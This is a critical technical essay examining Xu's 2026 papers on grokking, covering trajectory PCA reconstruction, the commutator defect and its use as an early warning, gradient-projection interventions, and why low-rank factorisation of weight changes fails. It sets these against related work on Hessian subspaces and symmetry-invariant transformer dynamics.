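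A better test is to compare runs that grok with runs that don't. Single-task runs without weight decay also had a moderately high first component. In the three-task experiment, networks trained without weight decay never generalised, and Xu found that their first component had a higher share, about 70–80% against 50–55% with weight decay. Similarly, in short windows of recent single-task updates, the leading directions stood out more in the runs that only memorised. Xu's explanation is that memorising follows a simpler path, and that learning general solutions moves the weights in more directions. If so, a concentrated path does not indicate generalisation.

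### Why a few components can rebuild a network

The small values of k* don't show that a network's solution is simple, even though they depend on accuracy as well as variance. A single direction is enough to rebuild any network. The final weights always lie on a straight line through the initial weights, so if v₁ is the direction of ΔW, the reconstruction formula returns the final network exactly with k = 1. This is true even of a network that has memorised random labels.

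PCA doesn't fit its directions to the endpoint, so k* measures how many of the path's main directions you need to get close enough to where it ended. This number depends partly on when the experimenter saves snapshots and stops training. If many snapshots come from late in training, when the weights are already near their final values, the first uncentred component will point almost straight at the endpoint. Rebuilding memorising networks in the same way and measuring their accuracy on the training set would be a useful control.

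An approximation of the weight change must be very close to preserve accuracy. In the multi-task study, Xu shortened the whole weight change by 5%, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The part removed had only 0.25% of the squared length of the full change. This helps explain why one component was not enough even when it held over 90% of the variance. In the two-task networks, the first k* components together held 99.2–99.9% of the variance.

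In the three-size study, Xu rebuilt only the shared body of each network and kept the final embeddings and output heads, which make up about 16% of the weights in the smallest model. Keeping them also made reconstruction easier, because those parts of the algorithm did not have to be recovered from the path.

Xu calls the initial weights plus three to five components a "dramatically compact representation" of a grokked model, but it is compact only if you don't count the components. For the smallest model, each component contains 315,427 numbers, as many as the model itself, so five components are five times the model's size. Finding them also requires snapshots from the training run. The result is better read as a description of how the network reached its solution than as a compressed version of it.

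### What drives the leading directions

Only the gradient part of an AdamW update depends on the task. Weight decay can produce a dominant direction on its own, because it shrinks the random initial weights in a straight line towards zero. With the settings of the single-task runs, it shrinks them by 95% in 3,000 steps, about as long as those networks took to grok addition. Later snapshots, measured relative to the initial weights, therefore all contain nearly the same vector, the negative of the initial weights. Uncentred PCA counts this shared vector in every snapshot, which may account for part of the 90–97% in the three-size study. Removing the direction of the initial weights from every snapshot and repeating the analysis would be a simple check. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though, because the runs without it also had concentrated paths.

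In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) directly measured how much the gradient and weight decay each contribute to the movement. The "spectral edge" is Xu's name for the few leading directions that stand out in a short window of recent updates. One network learned to track how deeply nested each position is in a string of brackets (Dyck), and another learned to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions (SCAN). Before grokking, the gradient supplied 97.6% of the squared movement along the leading direction for Dyck and 88.7% for SCAN. At grokking, these shares dropped to 5.3% and 0.2%, and weight decay supplied the rest. Late in training, the gradient's share rose to 87% for Dyck but only 2% for SCAN.

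The leading direction can therefore reflect learning at one stage and weight shrinking at another. This shrinking was no longer necessary to preserve the Dyck network's solution after grokking. When Xu switched off weight decay at that point, test accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 98.2% when weight decay continued.

Xu also found that deleting the two leading directions from the attention weights was very damaging, while deleting random directions had no effect. Yet moving the weights a short way along the leading direction barely changed the network's outputs. Xu's explanation is that the network depends on which way this direction points but not on the position along it. A simpler explanation may apply while weight decay dominates. Weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to their size, so a direction that comes mostly from it probably lies close to the weight vector. Deleting that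 direction would then remove much of the attention weights.

The evidence that the leading updates reflect the task is better for modular arithmetic. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) nudged the attention weights along the leading directions of 20 successive updates and recorded how much the internal activations changed for each pair of inputs. For addition, Xu averaged these changes over all pairs with the same sum and looked for periodic patterns. By the figure in Xu's lifecycle paper, one frequency had 19 times an even share, or about 40% of the total. Multiplication gave a similar result once Xu relabelled the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Subtraction involved a few frequencies, and a² + b² had no dominant one. The leading directions involved all the attention heads almost equally, so Xu could not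 trace them to a particular part of the network.

One measure in the same paper does separate grokking from memorising. In all 12 grokking runs, the gap between the second and third singular values of recent updates shrank by a factor of 15 to 110. It did not shrink comparably in any of the 12 runs on the same operations without weight decay. A smaller gap means that the second direction has become harder to tell from the third, although Xu interprets it as the top two directions separating from the rest. The gap would also shrink if all the updates became smaller. For two other tasks, Dyck and SCAN, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first direction instead separates from the second after grokking.

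### Measurements on language models

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) applied uncentred PCA to a language model with 51 million weights, trained on short children's stories. In each of the model's eight blocks, the first component accounted for 78–81% of the squared movement. A random walk gives almost exactly the same share, so this figure alone is not evidence of a preferred direction.

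Other measurements suggest that the path was not a random walk. The main directions of the first 4,000 steps and the remaining 6,000 were 71° apart, whereas those of two separate stretches of a random walk would be almost perpendicular. However, movement along the overall main direction reversed near step 5,100, after Xu doubled the weight of a secondary task at step 4,000, so later training undid some of the earlier movement.

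Xu attributes the main direction to the optimiser. Gradients from single batches had almost no alignment with this direction, while early in training the total change over 200 steps had a cosine of 0.15–0.32 with it. The method itself produces part of this contrast, because PCA computes the direction from those same changes. In a random walk of 50 equal steps, the cosine would start at about 0.2 and average about 0.13. When Xu replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, the path became even closer to a straight line. AdamW may therefore have added directions to the path, and a path can be concentrated without it.

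Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, looked for a boundary between signal and noise in windows of ten successive weight changes, each covering 200 steps. The "signal rank" is the position of the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values. The paper also writes it as k*, but it is unrelated to reconstruction. The signal rank was 2 for the 51-million-weight model, where the ratio of the second singular value to the third peaked at about 1.75. For GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, Xu reports a signal rank of 3.

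Ten changes can span at most ten directions, so the method would find a small number in any case. Xu replies that the rank did not change with windows of up to 25, and that pure noise would give ratios close to 1. The second point assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, but in Xu's own data the spread of the supposed noise was more than 200 times what that assumption predicts. The result for GPT-2 is weaker still. The ratio method gave a rank of 1 or 2, but Xu chose 3 because the ratio of the third singular value to the fourth tracked the validation loss best. That ratio peaked at only about 1.13. Xu acknowledges that, for GPT-2, the measure has no practical advantage over watching the validation loss.

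### The older debate about tiny subspaces

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer had already proposed in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) that learning may happen along a few directions. They studied the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Early in training, the gradient moved mostly into the space spanned by a few of them, about as many as there were classes in the dataset. This space then changed only slowly.

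Later experiments tested whether updates along those directions reduce the loss. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), the training loss stopped falling when updates were limited to the sharply curved directions, but fell as in ordinary training when updates used all the other directions instead. *BSFA* (2025), a paper on speeding up training, scaled the two parts of each update separately. Changing the size of the part along the sharply curved directions had little effect on the speed of learning, while changing the rest had a large effect. A common explanation is that steps across a steep valley overshoot and then reverse, so they mostly cancel out, while smaller steps along the valley floor add up.

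These results are compatible with Xu's, because trajectory PCA measures accumulated movement, in which most of the back-and-forth has already cancelled out. In the 51-million-weight model, Xu found that the main direction of the path was nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, which fits the later experiments. But the later experiments also show that a direction can hold most of the gradient and contribute little to learning, so finding out whether particular directions matter requires restricting training to them.

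Experiments of that kind have needed far more than five directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) measured how small changes to a network's initial weights affect its final weights. Training worked well when restricted to about 300 directions in which those changes shrank, and it worked when restricted to about 1,000 in which they grew. Xu took networks that had already memorised their training pairs and confined the gradient to 16 directions from the path of an earlier run. None of the 12 runs grokked, and random sets of 16 directions failed too.

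## Does training stay inside the subspace?

In the grokking experiments, training does not stay strictly inside the subspace. The runs confined to 16 directions failed, which suggests that training needs the rest of weight space. Xu still calls the execution subspace invariant, because of the test that takes two gradient steps in both orders.

### The commutator defect

Stepping on batch A and then on batch B takes the weights to θ_AB, and the opposite order takes them to θ_BA. The difference, δ = θ_AB − θ_BA, is the commutator. The commutator defect is the length of δ divided by the lengths of the two single steps:

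$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\|\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta\, g_A\| \cdot \|\eta\, g_B\|}$$

where g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point and η is the step size, which Xu sets to 0.001.

Suppose a network has a single weight w, at 0. The loss on batch A is (w − 1)²/2, the loss on batch B is (w + 1)²/2, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.01. Training on B and then A moves it to −0.1 and then to 0.01. The end points are 0.02 apart and the first steps are each 0.1 long, so the defect is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.1) = 2. If both losses were straight lines, the order would make no difference and the defect would be 0.

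For small steps,

$$\delta \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B),$$

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the loss on the two batches. Xu therefore uses the defect as a measure of curvature that doesn't require computing a Hessian. It measures other things too. Two identical batches give a defect of 0 however curved the loss is. And since the top of the fraction contains one gradient in each term while the bottom contains two, the defect also grows if the gradients shrink and the curvature stays the same. The test uses plain gradient steps, although the networks were training with AdamW.

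### Why ρ is always close to 1

To find out where the commutator points, Xu splits it into a part inside the execution subspace and a part δ⊥ perpendicular to it. The invariance measure is

$$\rho = \frac{\|\delta_\perp\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

The measure is 0 if the commutator lies entirely inside the subspace and 1 if it lies entirely outside. The subspace has 16 to 24 dimensions, which come from the paths of the eight attention matrices.

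Xu found ρ ≈ 1.000 in all 36 single-task combinations of operation, weight decay and seed. Networks that learned two or three tasks gave the same value at all five non-zero weight decays, even when Xu used the loss of one task for batch A and the loss of another for batch B. Xu concludes that curvature acts outside the subspace and does not deflect training from it.

But nearly any small subspace would give this result. A random subspace with K dimensions in a space of P dimensions captures about √(K/P) of a vector's length. With K = 24 and P = 290,000, that is 0.009. Xu measured this baseline too, and found that the execution subspace captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the commutator as random subspaces did:

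| Subspace | Share of the commutator's length inside | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 24 dimensions | 0.9% | 0.99996 |
| Execution subspace, at 1.8 times random | 1.6% | 0.99987 |
| Execution subspace, at 2.9 times random | 2.6% | 0.99965 |

All three values of ρ round to 1.000, so the ratios are more informative. They show that commutators align with the execution subspace more than expected by chance. Ratios below 1 would mean that commutators align with it less than expected.

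Xu replies that in so many dimensions only comparisons with random subspaces are meaningful, and that the ratio stays in the same range with 16 or 32 dimensions, so the small part inside the subspace has real structure. This is right, but Xu also says that the excess over random subspaces confirms "genuine geometric orthogonality". That doesn't follow, because the excess is evidence of slight alignment.

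Some of the alignment may come from the choice of baseline. The random directions spread over all 290,000 weights, while the execution directions involve only the attention matrices, which hold about 131,000 of them. If the commutator lay entirely in those matrices, random directions within them would already score √(290/131) ≈ 1.5. This can't explain all of the excess, but random directions drawn from the same matrices would be a fairer comparison.

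A more basic problem is that strict invariance implies ρ = 0, not ρ ≈ 1. If a gradient step on any batch kept the weights inside a subspace, θ_AB and θ_BA would both lie in it, and so would their difference. That would make ρ 0, which Xu treats as a sign that the subspace is not invariant. If only the average step stayed inside, steps on single batches could still leave the subspace, and ρ could take any value. So ρ ≈ 1 does not support invariance in either sense. The measurements show only that the main directions of the path hold a very small part of the commutator, though more than random directions do.

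Xu does not claim exact invariance and acknowledges that ρ can't distinguish runs that will grok from runs that won't, because it has the same value in every condition.

Xu also compared commutators with the movement of the weights. The average cosine between them was about 0.0015, the same as for random vectors. This shows only that the two are unrelated, although Xu says that training "actively avoids" the highly curved directions. There was some avoidance at a lower learning rate of 0.0001, where the cosine was 0.18–0.86 times the random value, but at 0.01 it was 1.4–1.8 times that value.

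The same paper's statements about another measurement are hard to reconcile. Xu projected commutators onto the subspace spanned by the leading singular vectors of the current weight matrices, and reports that nearly all of the commutator lay inside it in all 36 conditions. But Xu also gives shares below 0.5 for the operations that never grok, which are among the 36, and describes the commutator after grokking both as more than 90% inside this subspace and as having left it.

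### Removing the gradient outside the subspace

Interventions on training are better evidence. From step 500 onwards, Xu split each gradient into a part inside the subspace, g∥, and a part outside it, g⊥. The optimiser then received

$$g_\parallel + (1 - s)\, g_\perp,$$

where s is the strength of the intervention. Setting s = 1 removes the outside part completely. This was the setting of the 12 runs that failed to grok, which covered four operations.

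Xu sometimes interprets this as showing that grokking needs movement outside the subspace, and sometimes as showing that it needs movement along the subspace. Only the first interpretation fits the experiment, because the gradient inside the subspace was left intact. If that part of the gradient had been enough for generalisation, the runs should have grokked. Testing the second interpretation would require removing the part inside the subspace and keeping the rest.

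Even at s = 1, the weights could leave the subspace. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately, which changes the update's direction, and weight decay acts regardless of the gradient. So these runs lacked the information in the gradient outside the subspace, and no other kind of movement made up for it.

Complete removal (s = 1) also prevented grokking when the subspace was random, so that result doesn't show that the path's own directions are special. Xu relies on weaker interventions to show this. At s = 0.75, using the path directions delayed grokking by 600–800 steps (20–25%), whereas using random directions at intermediate strengths changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps.

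The random control probably had so little effect because AdamW is insensitive to the size of the gradient. A random 16-dimensional subspace holds only about 0.7% of the gradient's length, so at s = 0.75 almost the entire gradient shrinks to a quarter of its size. AdamW's rescaling cancels a constant factor, so training continues nearly as before. This would happen whether or not particular directions matter.

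The path directions probably contain much more of the gradient than the control directions do, so the intervention changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. After AdamW's rescaling, s = 0.75 roughly amounts to quadrupling the part inside the subspace and leaving the part outside unchanged. The delay therefore shows that exaggerating the main directions of the path slows grokking. A better control would use other directions that contain as much of the gradient, or use plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

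### The same experiment with several tasks

Xu repeated the removal experiment on networks learning two or three tasks, but removed smaller amounts. The table gives the mean step at which the tasks grokked.

| Share of outside gradient removed | Two tasks | Three tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 14,050 | 22,400 |
| 1% | 18,100 | 28,400 |
| 2% | 21,050 | 36,200 |
| 3% | 23,400 | 32,500 |
| 5% | 36,900 | 32,000 |
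| 7% | 42,500 | 50,100 |
| 10%, 15% and 25% | not within 50,000 | not within 60,000 |
| 50% | 36,850 | no result listed |

All of these runs used one seed and one setting of weight decay, which Xu lists as a limitation. Removing more also did not always delay grokking more. With two tasks, removing 10% prevented grokking within the budget, but with 50% removed the network grokked at about the same step as with 5% removed. With three tasks, removing 5% caused less delay than removing 2%. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu reports that removing 25% with two tasks delayed grokking from about 13,900 to 23,700 steps for the same seed, which contradicts the table.

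Xu suggests that two-task networks recover at 50% because they have spare routes to generalisation that open up only when the main route is badly disrupted. In this explanation, three-task networks lack such routes, but the results listed for them stop at 25%, where two-task networks also failed.

Ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the pattern. Removing 1% of the outside gradient barely changes the update, so a 29% delay from it would be surprising. With the same seed and settings and nothing removed, Xu reports that the three-task network grokked addition at step 25,600 in this experiment but at step 30,500 in the main results. The step limit may also explain the apparent sudden failure at 10%. The two-task run with 7% removed grokked at step 42,500, so a run only 18% slower would have counted as a failure.

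### Pushing along the commutator

Xu also tested whether more movement along commutators would make grokking happen sooner. Every 50 steps after step 500, Xu pushed the weights along a newly computed commutator by 50 to 500 times the length of a gradient step. In other runs, Xu pushed them equally far in random directions. All 27 runs generalised at around step 3,200, about the usual time. Xu concludes that a high defect is not enough to cause grokking.

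The pushes may have been too weak to test this. Xu caps the gradient's length at 1, so at a learning rate of 0.001 a plain gradient step is at most 0.001 long. If the pushes were multiples of that, the largest was 0.5. An ordinary AdamW step can be that long, because each of the 290,000 weights can move by about 0.001.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports different responses from networks trained on other tasks, bracket depth (Dyck) and command translation (SCAN). On Dyck, a single push along the commutator brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push prevented grokking within the training budget, while repeated noise perpendicular to the gradient sped it up. Xu reports a 32% speed-up over the fastest normal run, but the step counts given, 8,500 against 9,500, amount to about 11%. Noise also helped on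 Dyck, so the benefit may not be specific to commutators.

Removing the gradient outside the subspace delayed grokking on both tasks but did not prevent it. The Dyck network grokked at about step 4,500 and the SCAN network at about step 28,500. These results support the conclusion that restricting movement outside the subspace slows grokking on every task and prevents it on some. This is weaker than Xu's claim that such movement is universally necessary.

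### Does the defect predict grokking?

Xu proposes the commutator defect as an early warning of grokking. The warning comes at the first step where the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level. In all 12 single-task runs that grokked, the warning came 600–1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, and 1,117 steps before on average.

The defect also rose in the two operations that never grokked, to 30–50 times its early level. It eventually rose to 500–2,000 times in the runs that grokked, but Xu notes that the early curves overlap, so this difference is visible only afterwards. Without weight decay, operations that normally grok showed a similar rise but did not generalise. An alarm set at ten times the early level would therefore have gone off in many runs that never grokked.

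The order of events was similar on Dyck and SCAN. Of 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked, with onset leading by 200 to 65,000 steps. Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked, and onset preceded grokking in 11 of them. The other grokked without any detectable onset, so the signal isn't strictly necessary either, at least with this threshold. In a smaller comparison, Xu reports no false positives among six runs without weight decay, but only in the sense that none of them grokked. A false positive would be a run in which the defect rose and grokking did not follow.

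Onset was also a poor predictor of *when* a network would grok. At a learning rate of 0.001, onset came at step 200 in all three Dyck runs, but they grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At 0.0001, the runs with earlier onset grokked later. The run with onset at step 1,000 grokked last, at step 44,000, and the one with onset at step 13,500 grokked first, at step 29,000.

Xu fits the lead time as a power of the grokking time, with exponents of 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. Because all three exponents are above 1, Xu argues that the warning is most useful when training is slow. But the lead is just the grokking time minus the onset time, so its share of training grows whenever grokking comes later and onset stays early. On SCAN, onset moved only between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking ranged from step 1,700 to step 115,000. The fitted formula also fails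 for the slowest of these runs. It gives a lead of about 140,000 steps for a network that grokked at step 115,000, which would put the warning before training began.

In all 42 cases Xu counts in the multi-task experiments, the onset of the defect came before grokking. However, 27 of these cases come from nine networks with three tasks each, and they are not independent because the tasks in a network share one defect curve. For two tasks, the lead was 53% of the grokking time at a weight decay of 1, 5% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.1. An experimenter watching the defect would know that something in training had changed, but not whether or when the network would generalise.

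### A subspace that training provably doesn't leave

Strict invariance is possible under stronger assumptions. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, proved it for attention-only transformers on tasks in which the network reads blocks of tokens (symbols) and predicts the next token. One such task is associative recall: if the sequence contains the pair "a b" and later ends in "a", the answer is "b". Some pairs are also fixed associations that the network can memorise in its weights. The theorem makes six main assumptions:

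- The fixed pairs are interchangeable, so relabelling tokens in a way that keeps partners together gives equally valid data.
- Each block has a random offset in position.
- Tokens without a fixed partner get new random vectors in every sequence.
- The vectors for tokens and positions are perpendicular and have length one.
- Each head's query and key matrices count as one learnable matrix, their product.
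- The value and output matrices are fixed, and different heads write to perpendicular subspaces.

It also assumes plain gradient descent, with the gradient averaged over all possible data. Under these conditions, weights that are in the subspace at one step stay in it for the rest of training.

The proof uses symmetry. Relabelling the tokens or shifting the blocks leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must have the same symmetry, which only a few kinds of matrix have. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) had used a simpler version of this argument in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They assumed that rotating or reflecting all the item vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged. The part of the average gradient that compares items with each other must then stay the same under every rotation and reflection, so it must be a multiple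 of the identity matrix. If the vectors have D entries, this part has D² entries, but a single number determines them all. In their network, with all weights starting at zero, the argument reduced 28D² weights to 19 coordinates.

The 2026 theorem gives 28 coordinates for a transformer with two layers and one head per layer: 4 for the first attention layer, 16 for the second and 8 for the output. The count doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary or the length of the vectors, but it grows with the number of layers and heads. By the same formula, a third layer brings it to 100. Each coordinate is the strength of one elementary action, such as attending to the previous position. When Musat and colleagues trained the two-layer network, most of the learning took place in four of them:

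| Coordinate | Action |
| --- | --- |
| α | the first layer attends to the previous token |
| β | the second layer looks for a place where the first layer retrieved the current token |
| γ | the output is the token that the second layer retrieved |
| δ | the output is the current token's memorised partner |

The first three form an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The fourth (unrelated to the commutator δ) outputs memorised answers.

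Muşat and colleagues also projected the network back onto these four coordinates after every training step, and it learned in nearly the same way as an unrestricted network. In the earlier study by Muşat and colleagues, an induction head emerged slightly faster when only its three coordinates could change. Xu's networks, by contrast, failed to grok when the gradient was limited to 16 path directions. Those directions came from PCA, which picks out the directions of largest movement, whereas the symmetry argument identifies directions that gradient descent can use without needing any others.

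Knowing the coordinates also lets Musat and colleagues predict how the two solutions compete. Once the network uses the memorised solution, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to a fraction f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v of its previous size. Here f_r is the share of rare tokens, and f_v is the share of common tokens whose next token differs from their usual partner. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.19, so a good memorised solution greatly slows the growth of the general one.

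Musat and colleagues proved that the weights stay in the subspace once they are in it, but not that they reach it from an ordinary random start. In their experiments, the weights did become aligned with the subspace during training. The proof doesn't cover AdamW, which rescales each weight separately and so can break the symmetry. It also doesn't cover grokking, because it assumes that every step uses the gradient over all possible data, which leaves no held-out examples on which the network could generalise late. In modular addition, training uses a fixed random part of the table, which breaks the full table's symmetries.

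## Why did attempts to factorise the learned weights fail?

The attempts failed at least partly because Xu factorised the weight change ΔW, which in networks trained with weight decay contains almost the whole random starting matrix with its sign reversed. Random matrices don't compress, whatever the network has learned. Xu's explanation is that the learned algorithms depend on coordinated changes across all the weight matrices, so no matrix can lose much of its rank. The published experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

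### Compressing each matrix separately

Xu used the three-task networks from the three-size study, which covered 15 combinations of model size and weight decay. The intact networks averaged 98–99.7% accuracy over the three tasks, while guessing gives about 1%.

Per-matrix SVD takes the weight change of one matrix, keeps its k largest rank-one pieces, and adds them to the initial weights:

$$W_{\text{rebuilt}} = W_{\text{initial}} + [\Delta W]_k$$

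Xu did this to every matrix in the shared body at once, 12 in the smallest model and 24 in the other two, and left the embeddings and output heads at their final values. At rank 64, the mean accuracies were:

| Weight decay | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 67% | 87% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 38% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 29% | 19% |
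| 1.0 | 4% | 3% | 8% |

According to the same paper's introduction, accuracy at rank 64 is about 1%, which doesn't match any of these results. The drop in accuracy depends strongly on weight decay, and with weak decay the models keep much of their accuracy. The three columns are also not quite comparable, because rank 64 is half the full rank in the two smaller models but only a quarter in the largest.

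Even so, this is poor compression. Storing a rank-64 version of a 128 × 128 matrix takes 64 pairs of 128-entry vectors, or 16,384 numbers, the same as the matrix itself. Xu reports that most conditions needed 80–100 pieces or more to recover, and stresses that half of the pieces hold nearly 90% of the squared size of the change, so the small pieces must matter.

By contrast, the networks kept more than 99% of their accuracy when Xu truncated only the changes to the output heads to rank 64. Xu concludes that the incompressible part of the solution is in the body. But the comparison favours the heads, because rank 64 is two thirds of a head's maximum rank of 97 and each answer passes through only one head. Errors in the body pass through several layers and can build up.

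### Looking for patterns shared between matrices

Xu also tried joint SVD, which could in principle find structure that several matrices share. Xu flattened the change in each matrix into one long row, padded the shorter rows with zeros, stacked the rows into a table, and took the SVD of the result. Truncating at rank r then describes all the changes as mixtures of the same r patterns.

With r equal to half the number of matrices, accuracy was 1–11%. In the largest model at a weight decay of 0.1, accuracy was 48% with 20 patterns and 99% with all 24.

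This failure reveals little about the learned algorithms, because joint SVD compares entries by their position. The entry in row 5, column 9 of a query matrix has no particular relation to the entry in the same position of a feed-forward matrix. Renumbering the hidden units of a feed-forward block leaves the network's answers unchanged but changes which entries line up, and therefore the patterns. If the 12 rows are unrelated and about equally long, six patterns can capture only about half of their total squared size. A network that had only memorised its training pairs would probably fail this test too.

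Trajectory PCA did much better, reaching 93–99% accuracy with five components of the training path. The abstract on Xu's submission page says that three to five components recover over 95% of the final accuracy, but three components gave accuracies from 57% to 99%.

### Pruning and scaling

Xu's multi-task study includes similar tests on networks that learned addition and multiplication. Truncating the change in each weight matrix to rank 64 reduced accuracy to 0.8–1.1%, while full rank gave 99.6% on addition and 99.9% on multiplication. Xu calls this all-or-nothing, but the later results at weaker decay were more gradual.

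For magnitude pruning, Xu kept the entries of the weight change that were largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero. Keeping half of the entries preserved 99.3% of the squared size of the change but left accuracy at chance. Accuracy began to recover only when Xu kept 80% of the entries.

In the scaling test, lengthening or shortening the whole weight change by 5% left accuracy at 0.7–1.5%. Xu concludes that the solution sits at an extremely precise point in weight space.

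Not every grokked network is this sensitive to changes in its weights. Mehendale and Chopra added random noise to both weight matrices of a small feed-forward network that had learned addition modulo 97. Noise with a spread 30% as large as that of each matrix's entries left test accuracy at 71%. They tested only one network this way, and its architecture and training differed from Xu's, but the result shows that an exact solution can tolerate fairly large random errors.

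### Xu's explanation

Xu calls this combination of results "holographic encoding". In Xu's account, a few directions of coordinated change across all the matrices specify the solution, but implementing it takes nearly the full rank of every matrix. The name fits only loosely, because a fragment of a real hologram still shows the whole image, though less sharply, whereas Xu's networks often failed almost completely when part of the weight change was missing.

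Xu also reports that the three tasks can be separated by the gradient directions they depend on, even though the trajectory components can't be assigned to single tasks. If so, analysing one matrix at a time could miss how the network works. Xu concludes, for example, that removing an unwanted behaviour might require changing the whole network instead of editing a few matrices.

The two papers disagree about what the leading trajectory components do. Xu's multi-task study describes them as a scaffold for memorisation and says that the first three contribute nothing to generalisation. The three-size study says that the first two give roughly 40–60% accuracy and capture the coarse structure of the solution. The multi-task study's own detailed results are closer to the second description. For one three-task network with a weight decay of 1, they were:

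| Components | Addition | Multiplication | x² + y² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 37% | 48% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 74% | 89% | 95% |
| 5 | 97% | 99.9% | 99% |

A single component gives accuracy far above chance here, and three are enough for most of the accuracy. Accuracy drops with two, which shows that adding part of a weight change can make a network worse.

### The neural-tangent-kernel argument

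In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu later proposed a mathematical reason for holographic encoding. The argument uses the Jacobian J, a table of how much a slight change to each weight would change each output on each training example. The neural tangent kernel, JJᵀ, describes how much a gradient step that corrects one output also changes the others. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output change across the training examples, and gradient descent learns the patterns with large eigenvalues fastest.

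The argument goes like this:

1. Only a few eigenvectors q₁, …, q_k have large eigenvalues, so training mostly changes the outputs along these patterns.
2. To change the outputs along a pattern q, gradient descent moves the weights along Jᵀq. The training path therefore lies in the span of k such directions.
3. Each Jᵀq has entries in every weight matrix. For a generic Jacobian, the part that falls in any one matrix has full rank.
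4. Trajectory PCA can find the k directions because it looks at all the weights together. SVD of a single matrix can't.

Xu states this as a proposition and refers to separate notes for the full analysis. The proposition shows how a low-dimensional path and full-rank changes can coexist. However, the argument depends mostly on the assumption in step 3 that the Jacobian is generic, which is probably false for a grokked network.

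The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over the training examples, and each term multiplies the matrix's input vector by an error signal from the output. The rank of the sum can't exceed the number of independent input vectors. If the activations occupy about ten dimensions, as in the networks that learn addition by rotation, the gradients have a rank of about ten at most. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, an extreme case, the position that produces the answer always holds the same symbol, so the gradient of each head's query matrix has rank one. Early in training the activations occupy more dimensions, and AdamW rescales individual entries of the gradient, which can raise the rank of the update. So step 3 might still hold in practice, but not simply because J is generic.

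The proposition also leaves out weight decay, which moves the weights directly towards zero whatever the Jacobian is. Truncation is more harmful when weight decay is stronger. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* proposes that this happens because decay suppresses the dominant components of each matrix, so the small ones make up more of its squared size. But Xu's measurements don't show this shift. In the two smaller models, the distribution of singular values in ΔW was almost the same at every weight decay.

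### The starting weights inside ΔW

A simpler explanation follows from the training settings, though Xu's papers don't discuss it. The calculations here are inferences from Xu's published numbers, and Xu has not reported them.

At a weight decay of 1, AdamW's decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at each step. By step 13,000, roughly when the two-task networks grokked, about two millionths of the starting weights remain (0.999¹³⁰⁰⁰). Weaker decay removes the starting weights more slowly, but the networks trained with it also took longer to grok. The table applies the same calculation to the mean steps at which Xu's two-task networks grokked addition.

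| Weight decay | Step | Starting weights left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 0.0002% |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 0.006% |

The final weights contain almost nothing of the starting weights, except for any parts that the gradient may have rebuilt because the network came to rely on them. ΔW is therefore the final matrix minus a nearly independent random matrix. Random matrices are full-rank, so ΔW will be too, even if the final matrix has only a few important directions. For example, if a run had no training data and the weights decayed to zero, ΔW would equal the starting weights with the sign reversed.

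A 2 × 2 example shows how this interferes with truncation:

$$W_{\text{initial}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{final}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The final matrix has rank one, so truncating it to rank one changes nothing. But ΔW has rank two, because training also had to remove the −1. The larger of its two rank-one pieces holds 80% of its squared size. Adding only that piece to the initial matrix gives 3 and −1 on the diagonal, so the learned 3 is correct but the random −1 remains.

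### Comparison with a random matrix

If ΔW consists mostly of starting weights, its singular values should look like those of a random matrix. For a large square matrix with independent random entries, the quarter-circle law gives their distribution. After rescaling, the singular values lie between 0 and 2 with density

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{4 - s^2}.$$

The largest 51% of the singular directions therefore hold 90% of the squared size, and the largest 77% hold 99%. For the two smaller models, Xu reports 50–52% for the 90% threshold and 80% for the 99% threshold.

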